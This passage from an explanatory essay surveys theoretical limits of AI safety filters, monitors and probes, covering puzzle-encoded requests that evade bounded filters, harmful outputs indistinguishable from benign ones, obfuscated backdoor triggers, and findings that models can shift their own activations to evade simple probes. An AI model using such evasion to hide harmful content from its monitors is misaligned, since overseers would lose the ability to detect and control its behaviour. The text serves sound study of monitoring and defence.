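Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a related argument that a fast filter can't follow the model's long chains of reasoning. They also tested several kinds of filter on a range of models. The rate of harmful output fell as the filters used more computation, but levelled off above zero in every case. This is weak evidence that some harmful output will always get through, because they used keywords to decide what was harmful. If the keywords also match some harmless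 answers, even a perfect filter would appear to let harm through.

More computation helps only if the evidence is there to find. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves a ceiling for any monitor that sees a single trace:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless traces passed. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of harmless traces, $P_0$, differs from that of violating traces, $P_1$. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.5, the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 75%, so one that scores 65% could improve by at most ten points.

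By the same reasoning, a slower filter could catch puzzle prompts, because anyone with time to solve them can almost always tell them from harmless ones. An attack divided among unlinkable accounts looks like a similar problem to a provider, but its prompts may not differ from harmless ones at all, in which case more computation won't help.

### Harm hidden in the answer

An output classifier can recognise a harmful answer in plain text even when the prompt hides the request, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for outputs. For any model $M$, they construct a model $M'$ and a measure of harm such that the answers of $M'$ are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from those of $M$. This holds even if the filter sees the prompt and uses more computation than the model.

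This is possible because the answer now contains the puzzle, and neither the model nor the filter has to solve it. The harm appears only when the puzzle is solved in the outside world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The result plausibly applies to consequences that take years to emerge. It is less worrying for a weapon recipe, because the theorem allows the measure of harm to be chosen along with the model. A recipe has to be readable to be useful, and if an attacker can unlock it in an hour without a secret key, a filter with the same amount of time and similar computers can too.

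A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them has limits too. Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive a certain class of edits if a watermark (a statistical mark in generated text) could survive them too. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers rewriters that treat similar prompts similarly and leave safe ones unchanged. If prompts vary smoothly from safe to unsafe, such a rewriter also has to leave prompts on the boundary unchanged, so it can't make every output safe. By itself, this argument shows only that borderline prompts get through, and it doesn't apply to classifiers that can reject a prompt.

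### Filters that see inside the model

Ball and colleagues' theorems on prompts cover filters that have no access to the model's internals. A probe reads those internals, so it can use the results of computation the model has already done. In Ball and colleagues' construction, $M'$ finishes by running the original model on the decoded request. A probe applied at that step would receive the same activations as if the user had asked openly, so the puzzle wouldn't hide the request from it. The probe has to keep running while the model works, because it would detect nothing when the model first reads the prompt.

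Even access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee detection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on a secret, randomly chosen trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender receives one input and a complete description of the model, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

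The defender can win if the model belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided the alteration affects few enough inputs. The defender learns a more normal version of the model and checks whether the two agree on the input. For small decision trees with random inputs, the defender only needs to check whether the input ends up on an unusually long branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once. But for general circuits of practical size, the attacker can scramble the description so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks are probably closer to general circuits than to decision trees, though developers don't deliberately scramble them in ordinary training.

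Models might also learn to evade probes. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that only three of ten models could shift their own activations while the sentence they were processing stayed fixed. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can use such control to evade simple probes. Neither result depends on a cryptographic puzzle, so a probe can miss an attack even when Ball and colleagues' argument does not apply to it.

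The obvious response is to combine filters. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, prove that a designer can split a system's requirements into parts, secure each part separately and combine them. This is useful only if each part can be made secure. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an extra monitor improves a group's ability to distinguish inputs only if it can distinguish two inputs that none of the others can. A second text filter with as little time as the first would also fail to distinguish a puzzle prompt from a harmless one, so it would add nothing against this attack, but a probe that reads the decoded request could distinguish them.
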